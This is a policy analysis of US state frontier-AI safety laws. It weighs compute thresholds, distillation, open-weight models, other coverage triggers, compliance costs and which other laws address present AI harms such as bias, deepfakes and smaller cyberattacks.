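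The comparison is inexact because the margins of error on the three scores overlap and Epoch labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. Grok 4 may also have been unusually inefficient, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports a suspicion that the model lacked improvements other companies had made. Still, an error large enough to close the eighty-six-fold gap seems very unlikely.

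The yearly rate is much less certain. The studies Ho reviewed give ranges from 1.1 to 300 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets a high figure by estimating how fast later developers cut the compute needed for an ability someone has already reached. That is the relevant rate for a company like Cedar. But Ho warns that developers can tune models to do well on benchmarks, and that researchers often don't know how much compute a model took, so any single estimate is questionable.

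Some improvements seem to save more compute at larger scales, which favors compute limits. In an experiment Ho describes, replacing an older type of neural network with a modern one cut the compute needed 6.3-fold for a run of 10^15 operations and 26-fold for one of 3 × 10^16. If this pattern holds for today's models, the biggest developers gain most from new ideas, and small ones catch up more slowly than the averages suggest. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, a hundred-millionth of the legal limit.

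Efficiency gains also help the companies above the limit, so at any one time the developers with the most compute will probably still lead. But as methods improve, models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations will gain abilities that once required more. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will also cross the limit with models that are far from the frontier. A fixed limit can therefore come to miss dangerous models while covering ordinary ones.

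### Distillation

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, is a shortcut to the same result. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97 percent of the stronger model's performance with 3 percent of the training compute.

California's law gives little protection against distillation. Alder must explain how it secures its unreleased model weights, but a rival can distill a released model by asking it many questions. In 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

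CSIS thinks New York had good reason to drop its clause on distilled models, because developers may find other ways to make small models powerful that such a clause would not cover.

But distilled models may be less capable than their scores suggest. The Decoder connects the accusation to Kimi K3's results, which were close to the frontier on popular benchmarks but far behind on difficult hacking tasks. A student model can learn its teacher's answers to common questions without learning to solve new ones. If this is generally true, distillation spreads dangerous abilities more slowly than it raises test scores.

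### Computing at the time of use

SB 53 does not count the operations used to run a model. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and a user can pay for more of this work. Epoch found that on some benchmarks, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most modern language models.

The amounts involved are tiny by the standards of the law. In its simulated attacks on a company network, AISI let each model use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. A model with 500 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter to produce each token:

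2 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^8 = 10^20 operations

That is a millionth of the compute limit. An attacker could make a thousand attempts and use a thousandth of it.

Running a model for longer cannot make up for everything it lacks. In AISI's test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 through the first eleven steps of the attack and then stalled. Training still limits how much extra computing can help, so measuring training compute is still somewhat useful.

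### Biological models

A model trained on DNA or protein sequences can suggest new ones, which might be more useful to a weapon maker than anything a chatbot could offer. These models are small. Epoch searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none publicly disclosed.

President Biden's 2023 order dealt with this by setting a separate limit of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general limit. California, New York and Illinois copied only the general limit. Lowering it would not bring these biological models under the three laws, because the laws cover only general-purpose models.

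The state laws cover large general models, which might guide an amateur through each step of making a weapon, so more people could make one. They leave out biological sequence models, which are of little use to someone who cannot work in a laboratory but could help an expert make a more dangerous weapon.

### Open-weight models, a few months behind

Efficiency and distillation matter most for open-weight models, because a developer can't take back a model once it has released the weights. AISI says releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them.

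The best open models are close behind the closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models take to match scores that closed models reached earlier. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other measures give longer gaps. In May, Epoch AI put open models' average lag in general ability at four months, and its *Open-weight models* put their lag in hacking at six to seven months as of October. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The shortest estimates probably make open models look more capable than they are, for the same reason that distillation does.

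AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, in July. They gave it 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser (CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 never turned one into full control of the program, while the most capable models did so in 20 cases on average. In the simulated attack on a company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten tries. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could break into a small, weakly defended business if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

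Moonshot's models may well be below the legal threshold of 10^26 operations. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, so a successor trained with ten times as much compute would still be under the threshold. Moonshot also claims that Kimi K3's design gets 2.5 times more intelligence from each unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. If a future Kimi model did exceed the threshold, California would find it hard to collect a fine from a company in China.

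Open models are also cheap to run. AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both models solved every time. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year on several kinds of benchmark, with better algorithms accounting for about threefold.

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The agency attributed the rise to attackers combining widely available hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers give criminals unauthorized access to models that run on a company's own servers, so open models are only part of the cause.

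The NCSC's report is good evidence that attackers can do damage without a frontier model. It is weaker evidence of catastrophic risk, because the agency also said none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new. Polls by Epoch and Ipsos found no detectable increase between June and September in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But the polls would have missed most of the attacks the NCSC described, because these began in September and hit organizations.

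Open models may soon do more than repeat known attacks. In October, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

Defenders also use open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during the attack by OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A rule that kept such models off the internet would also have denied Hugging Face that tool.

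Model size thus seems to track some dangers better than others. The largest developers are still the most likely source of an attack that nobody could carry out before, which is the kind of danger the state laws target. But AISI's estimates imply that the same ability may be available without safeguards four to seven months later, possibly in a model that no state law covers. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

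### Other ways to decide who is regulated

Legislators have tried or proposed several alternatives to a fixed compute limit. The table shows how each would treat a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, about as many as Kimi K2.5. The EU's strictest duties and California's proposed AB 1 both start at 10^25, so a limit lowered to that level would still not cover this model.

| What triggers the duties | Can they start before training? | Would they reach the small model? |
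|---|---|---|
| A fixed limit of 10^26 or 10^25 operations | Yes | No |
| The company's research spending | Yes | Only if the company spends enough in total |
| A test of what the model can do | No | Yes, if the test measures the right danger |
| Designation by an official | Rarely | Yes, once an official identifies it |
| A compute limit that an agency can revise | Yes | Only if the agency lowers the limit far enough |

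**Research spending.** A company that finds a more efficient method usually spends the savings on more research, so a spending test still covers it when its models get smaller. The test also counts research that a limit on a single model misses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* indicates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent only $6 million on its R1 model, but CSIS thinks the work that led to it cost much more. A Michigan bill would address such cases by covering models that cost more than $5 million if the developer had spent over $100 million on models in the past year.

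Spending limits can become as outdated as compute limits. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023 and about $100 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, although the later figure includes the cost of serving customers. AB 1's limit of $100 million a year in frontier research will cover more companies as the industry grows, including some far behind the leaders. A spending test also misses a company that cheaply copies other companies' models, which may be the harder problem.

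**Capability tests** come closest to measuring danger itself. The federal program of June 2026 already uses one, a classified test of hacking ability. Whether a model is covered can depend on which test the law uses. Kimi K3, for example, would be exempt if the trigger were full control of the Chrome software, but covered if it were one complete network attack in ten tries.

Results also vary with the tester's effort. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not look for ways to improve their performance, and a developer hoping to avoid regulation would have even less reason to look. A hacking test also doesn't measure whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, so a state would need a separate test for each danger. Representative Lofgren objected to SB 1047 in 2024, saying that standardized tests did not exist, though governments have since made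 real progress on tests for hacking.

Testing works best before release, especially for open models. The federal program is a poor example of this because it did not yet cover open models, The Next Web reported in August.

The EU uses two compute thresholds and a regulator's judgment to decide which rules apply to a model. According to CSIS, the developer of a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^23 operations must provide technical documentation and a copyright policy. Above 10^25, the developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against attack. The European AI Office can apply these stricter rules to a smaller model if it decides that the model poses a systemic risk.

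This could reach Kimi K2.5, and the lower tier gives the regulator some information to base a decision on, while California collects nothing about models below its limit. But the regulator will often learn that a model is dangerous only after its release, when an open model has already been widely copied. A small developer also cannot know in advance whether it will be chosen.

California considered a weaker version. A draft of SB 53, quoted by CSIS, required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers might create substantial catastrophic risk. Covering those developers would still have taken a new law. CSIS suggests that the provision might have eased Newsom's worry about small models, but the legislature dropped it.

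Letting an agency change the compute limit would avoid some of these problems. CSIS favors allowing both increases and decreases, but choosing between them is difficult. To keep up with a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency, the agency would have to cut the limit from 10^26 to 10^24 within two years. At today's assumed price, a training run of that size costs $1 million, so the law would start to cover startups and university laboratories, which the limit was supposed to spare. But if Epoch's forecast of more than 200 models above 10^26 by 2030 is right, an agency that wanted to regulate only the leaders would have to raise the limit. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases, which suits a law about the leading companies but leaves smaller models for others to regulate.

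A law can combine these methods. Compute or research spending is easy to check and available early, so a law can use it to determine which companies must test their models. How much more a company has to do can then depend on the test results, and an official can add the occasional small model that the first step misses.

The measure needs to be more accurate when the duties attached to it are heavier. If California wrongly covers a harmless large model under SB 53, the developer has to write and publish some unnecessary documents. The same mistake might cost hundreds of millions of dollars if the state could stop a release or cap a company's research, and a limit of 10^26 operations would then be hard to defend as the only test.

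## What narrow laws spare and what they leave out

Supporters of frontier laws say binding only a few companies protects innovation, while critics say it leaves most of the harm from AI unregulated. Both are partly right. Narrow coverage keeps the laws' total cost low, but their light requirements probably do more to protect innovation. How much harm goes unregulated depends on which other laws apply to each harm.

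### What a frontier law costs the companies it binds

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 covers five to eight companies. There is no good public estimate of what those companies have spent to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), a fiscal analysis of the July 2025 draft, counted only the government's costs, including about $2 million a year for the state Justice Department. By comparison, the Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), California's fiscal adviser, estimated that a proposed commission to oversee certain frontier companies would cost the state tens of millions of dollars a year.

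The federal government once estimated how much time companies would spend complying with an AI reporting rule. Under President Biden's 2023 order, the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest models and owners of the largest computing clusters. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, reports that the department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Trade groups called this far too low. Rinehart, a researcher at AEI, notes that agencies often base such figures on their staff's judgment.

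The available estimate of the work needed to comply with a state frontier law comes from chatbots. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading models to read a version of the RAISE Act that still required audits and to estimate a developer's workload. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. This is weak evidence, but Rinehart opposed the bill and had no reason to prefer low numbers. At a generous $500 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to about $1.4 million.

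The Future Society, which is on the other side of the debate, reached a similar figure by a different method. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with the strictest rules then under discussion for general-purpose models in Europe, assuming that each model would need five extra staff for several months, outside evaluators and new paperwork. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the total was about €1.4 million, including €410,000 for the outside evaluation. The table applies a cost of $1.4 million to developers of different sizes.

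| Developer | Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | $20 billion | 0.007% |
| A company just above SB 53's revenue limit | $500 million | 0.28% |
| Birch, if it owed the full duties | $80 million | 1.75% |

The revenue test therefore spares Birch a noticeable expense, but a small one compared with the $200 million it spent on a training run. The Future Society also found that compliance costs shrink much more slowly than models do. They came to 0.07 percent of the investment in a model trained with 10^26 operations and 1.34 percent for one trained with 10^24. These percentages look especially low because the group counted the full price of buying the chips, which a developer can reuse. If Alder rented the computing for $100 million, the same compliance bill would be about 1.5 percent of the rental cost.

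These estimates exclude the cost of delay, which could be much larger. If a new model would earn Alder $1 billion a month, a one-month delay would cost about 700 times as much as the paperwork. SB 1047 could have stopped a release altogether, but SB 53 does not make developers wait for permission.

In August 2025, RAISE Act supporters Gounardes and Bores (2025) pointed out in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that companies including Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had already accepted similar rules by deciding to follow the EU's code of practice. That is good evidence that the largest developers can meet such duties, but weaker evidence that a company like Birch can. According to the Carnegie Endowment, New York's law adds little to the burden because it follows California's so closely.

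### What broader laws cost

A broad law can cost each business less than a frontier law costs Alder and still cost the economy far more. Economists working for California estimated that draft rules on automated decisions would require 240 to 360 hours of programming per business in the first year, at a cost of $21,874 to $32,810. The total for affected businesses was $835 million, according to Rinehart's article on AI legislation. If SB 53 cost eight companies $1.4 million each, the total would be $11.2 million, about one seventy-fifth of the $835 million.

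Cost estimates for broad laws also vary widely. Germany's statistical office estimated that complying with the EU's AI Act costs about $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year afterward for a high-risk system, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The initial cost is roughly twenty times California's figure, though the EU also requires more.

Governments would pay too, because they use AI to make decisions about people. StateScoop's *California's high-risk-AI bill projected to costs agencies millions, according to report* describes the official analysis of AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions in housing, employment, health care and similar areas. State and local agencies might have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The University of California's health system expected to pay more than $40 million initially and $24 million a year after that. The state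 water board feared that the bill could cover ordinary spreadsheets. AEI's *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* adds that the courts alone might need hundreds of millions a year. Agencies that want bigger budgets or dislike a bill have reason to estimate high. Still, the water board's complaint shows how a loose definition can raise costs without protecting anyone.

The industry's estimate that preemption would save the federal government $600 billion is the least useful of these figures. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) starts from a forecast that AI will raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035. It then credits the whole increase to preemption, which amounts to assuming that AI would add nothing to the economy while state laws remained in force.

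### What the GDPR did to small companies

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a broad technology law that economists have studied in detail. Since May 2018 it has governed how organizations of almost any size handle the personal data of people in the EU.

*Privacy regulation and firm performance* (Frey and Presidente, 2024) compared companies outside the EU that sold a lot to European consumers with others that sold little. After the GDPR took effect, profits at the more exposed technology companies fell by 2.1 percent, while their sales held steady. The effect faded after about a year, and smaller companies bore most of it. Frey and Presidente caution that something other than the law may have contributed. A 2022 draft of the paper reported an 8 percent fall in profits across all companies, but the published version does not repeat that figure.

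The effect on new products may have been much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new ones fell by 47 percent. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, which suggests that some of the missing apps would have succeeded.

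*GDPR* (2025), a paper from CNIL, the French agency that enforces the law, objects that the study partly measures Google's own actions in its store. The objection is fair, but Google's actions can't explain everything. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app.

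Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors also made fewer deals in the EU after May 2018, especially with newer companies and those that relied on data. A study reported by MIT Sloan found that the GDPR raised the cost of data for software companies by 24 percent. Demirer, one of the researchers, stressed that the study did not measure the benefits to consumers.

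The GDPR is a poor guide to SB 53's effects because it restricts the use of personal data, which many companies need, and applies even to a developer working alone. It is a better warning about laws like Colorado's original AI Act, which imposed a duty of care on small employers. But its example is a reason to exempt small companies, which a state can do without ignoring particular harms. A state could exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees and still regulate hiring software, deepfakes and chatbots at larger ones.

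Assemblymember Bores offers a more encouraging comparison in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. New York imposed cybersecurity rules on financial companies in 2017 and wider data-security rules in 2019, and Bores observes that Wall Street did not move away. Banks had many other reasons to stay in New York, so this shows only that the rules were bearable.

Like Anthropic, Bores argues that a minimum standard protects careful companies from rivals that test less and launch sooner. SB 53 offers only part of that protection, because it lets each company promise as little testing as it likes.

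### Startups that build on covered models

Most AI startups don't train frontier models. They pay for access to other companies' models, so a law that exempts them can still affect them through their supplier.

The effect on prices should be tiny. Suppose a startup sells accounting software built on Alder's model and pays Alder $1 million a year for access. If Alder passed its whole $1.4 million compliance cost on to customers in proportion to what they paid, the startup's bill would rise by $70.

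Contracts could matter more. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, written by a law firm for employers, expects vendors to copy SB 53's disclosures in their own documents. It advises businesses to ask vendors whether they follow similar safety frameworks. A bank might ask the accounting startup, which would then have to produce a document that no law requires. Brookings expects investors and buyers of companies to develop similar habits, and reports that some venture capital firms worry about the expense. On the other hand, the startup can now read Alder's published risk assessments before building on Alder's model. There is no good estimate of either the cost or the benefit.

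Startups that modify models face some legal uncertainty. CCIA complains that SB 53 does not clearly release the original developer from its duties after an unrelated company substantially changes its model. A cautious developer might therefore restrict what customers may change.

Losing access to a model would hurt a startup far more than any of this. When Anthropic disabled two models in June 2026, any product that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop running. A law's power to stop a model therefore matters more to startups than the number of developers it covers.

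### Who is responsible for which harm

SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 concern catastrophes. The table shows which laws apply to more common harms.

| Harm | Frontier laws | Other state law | Federal law | Can victims sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in hiring and lending | No | Civil rights and consumer laws; Colorado's new AI law from 2027 | Civil rights and fair-lending laws | Yes |
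| Chatbots that harm minors | No | Chatbot laws in some states | General ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Yes, for negligence or a defective product |
| Deepfakes and fraud | No | Bans on particular deepfakes; fraud laws | Take It Down Act; fraud laws | Yes, if they can find the culprit |
| Job loss | No | Extra layoff rules in some states | Notice of mass layoffs | Rarely |
| Cyberattacks below the catastrophic limit | Partly | Data-security and breach-notice laws | Criminal law on hacking | Sometimes, if a company was careless |
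| Misuse of small models | No | General consumer law | Criminal law, against the user | Yes, mainly against the user |

Existing laws apply to hiring and lending software whether or not it runs on a frontier model. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. A federal judge in California let the case go forward in 2024 on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In 2025 Massachusetts's attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest over its AI lending model.

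But they depend on someone noticing the problem, and federal enforcement has weakened. In April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about unintended discrimination.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had grown attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. A federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims in 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. SB 53 would not have applied to separate deaths like this one, however many occurred, because it covers only mass casualties from a single incident.

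States have responded with separate laws. California's companion chatbot law took effect in January 2026. The Colorado General Assembly (2026) passed one that will require operators to have suicide protocols and report annually, starting in January 2027. Its fiscal analysts expected the law to add so little work for the state that it needed no new money.

**Deepfakes and fraud.** In January 2026 Attorney General Bonta began investigating xAI after users of its Grok chatbot made sexual images of real people without their consent. SB 53 did not require xAI's safety framework to address such images. Other laws fill much of this gap. The federal Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them. Center Forward describes a California law that gives victims of deepfake pornography stronger grounds to sue, and a Texas law that also penalizes platforms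 for leaving the images up.

Fraud was illegal long before AI, but the culprits are hard to catch. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. Even if SB 53 covered fraud by people, that loss would be only one-fortieth of its $1 billion threshold.

No frontier law mentions job loss. Federal law requires many employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, and since March 2025 New York has asked employers filing its own layoff notices whether automation played a part. Layoff notices don't cover jobs that companies never offer. Rinehart told Congress's Joint Economic Committee that employment had fallen among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, while older workers' employment had stayed stable. He thinks one likely explanation is that AI has made it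 harder for inexperienced applicants to stand out. He advises Congress to look first to existing law.

**Smaller cyberattacks.** Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms, some above $500,000. If all 17 had paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the catastrophic limit. The hacker broke federal criminal law, and state laws can require the victims to notify the people whose data was stolen. SB 53 would probably not have required Anthropic to report the attack to California. The law may still help a little, because safeguards against using a model to attack a power grid can also prevent smaller attacks, such as stealing data from a clinic.

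In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that made fake nude images, partly under California's general unfair competition law. The suit drove several sites offline. No frontier law would have covered them, because image generators need far fewer than 10^26 computing operations.

That remedy comes too late when the harm comes from a weapon. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals showed that a small drug-discovery model could propose 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. Making a chemical weapon is a crime, but no state frontier law governs the model. In his article on the RAISE Act, Rinehart argues that the real danger is access to the ingredients for such weapons. Controls on ingredients are one of the few defenses left against the misuse of small models, but they don't prevent cyberattacks, which need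 no ingredients.

### A first step, one layer or a distraction?

Brookings presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Stricter measures have followed in Illinois's SB 315 and California's AB 1, but they still apply only to frontier developers and don't cover discrimination or deepfakes. Legislators won't learn much about hiring software from incident reports about runaway models, so SB 53 is a first step toward stronger frontier laws but does little to advance general AI regulation.

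A frontier law is one of many kinds of AI law. A House task force recommended in 2024 that Congress regulate AI by sector and use, and California now has separate laws on chatbots, deepfakes and pricing algorithms. A single law covering all of these areas would need very different duties for a hospital, a school and a company training a model.

Anyone who defends SB 53 as one layer of regulation should care whether the other layers exist, and some do not. According to Center Forward, Governor Newsom vetoed three bills in 2025: one setting stricter limits on children's chatbots, one requiring employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions, and one setting disclosure rules for digital replicas of people. He thought an existing law already dealt with the main problem the chatbot bill addressed, and he called the other two too broad and unclear.

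The harshest critics think talk of catastrophe diverts attention from people AI is hurting now. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender made this argument with two colleagues in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models. Companies' priorities give the argument some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by a large group of experts, finds that developers' safety frameworks put less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate images. State frontier laws require the largest developers to publish such frameworks but don't require them to cover those subjects.

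State legislators, however, have addressed present harms as well as catastrophic risks. They have passed far more laws on deepfakes than on frontier models. Broad bills on discrimination have met resistance, but no frontier law caused it.

The two sides also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. If the annual chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people is one in 1,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, which would justify a good deal of regulation. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is one death every ten years, and the money spent on regulation would do more good elsewhere. Nobody has the data to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

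The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that lawsuits deter harm poorly when the party at fault could not pay for it or would probably never be sued. His argument offers a way to compare the two kinds of harm without knowing the odds of either. Birch could not pay for a $1 billion disaster, which is a strong reason to regulate catastrophic risk in advance. But a woman rejected by biased software may never learn that she has a case, and a deepfake's maker may be impossible to find, so the argument also supports advance rules for some present harms.

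The criticism that frontier laws distract from present harms is most persuasive when a frontier law comes in exchange for giving up other protections. The June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act, for example, could have removed state protections against those harms.
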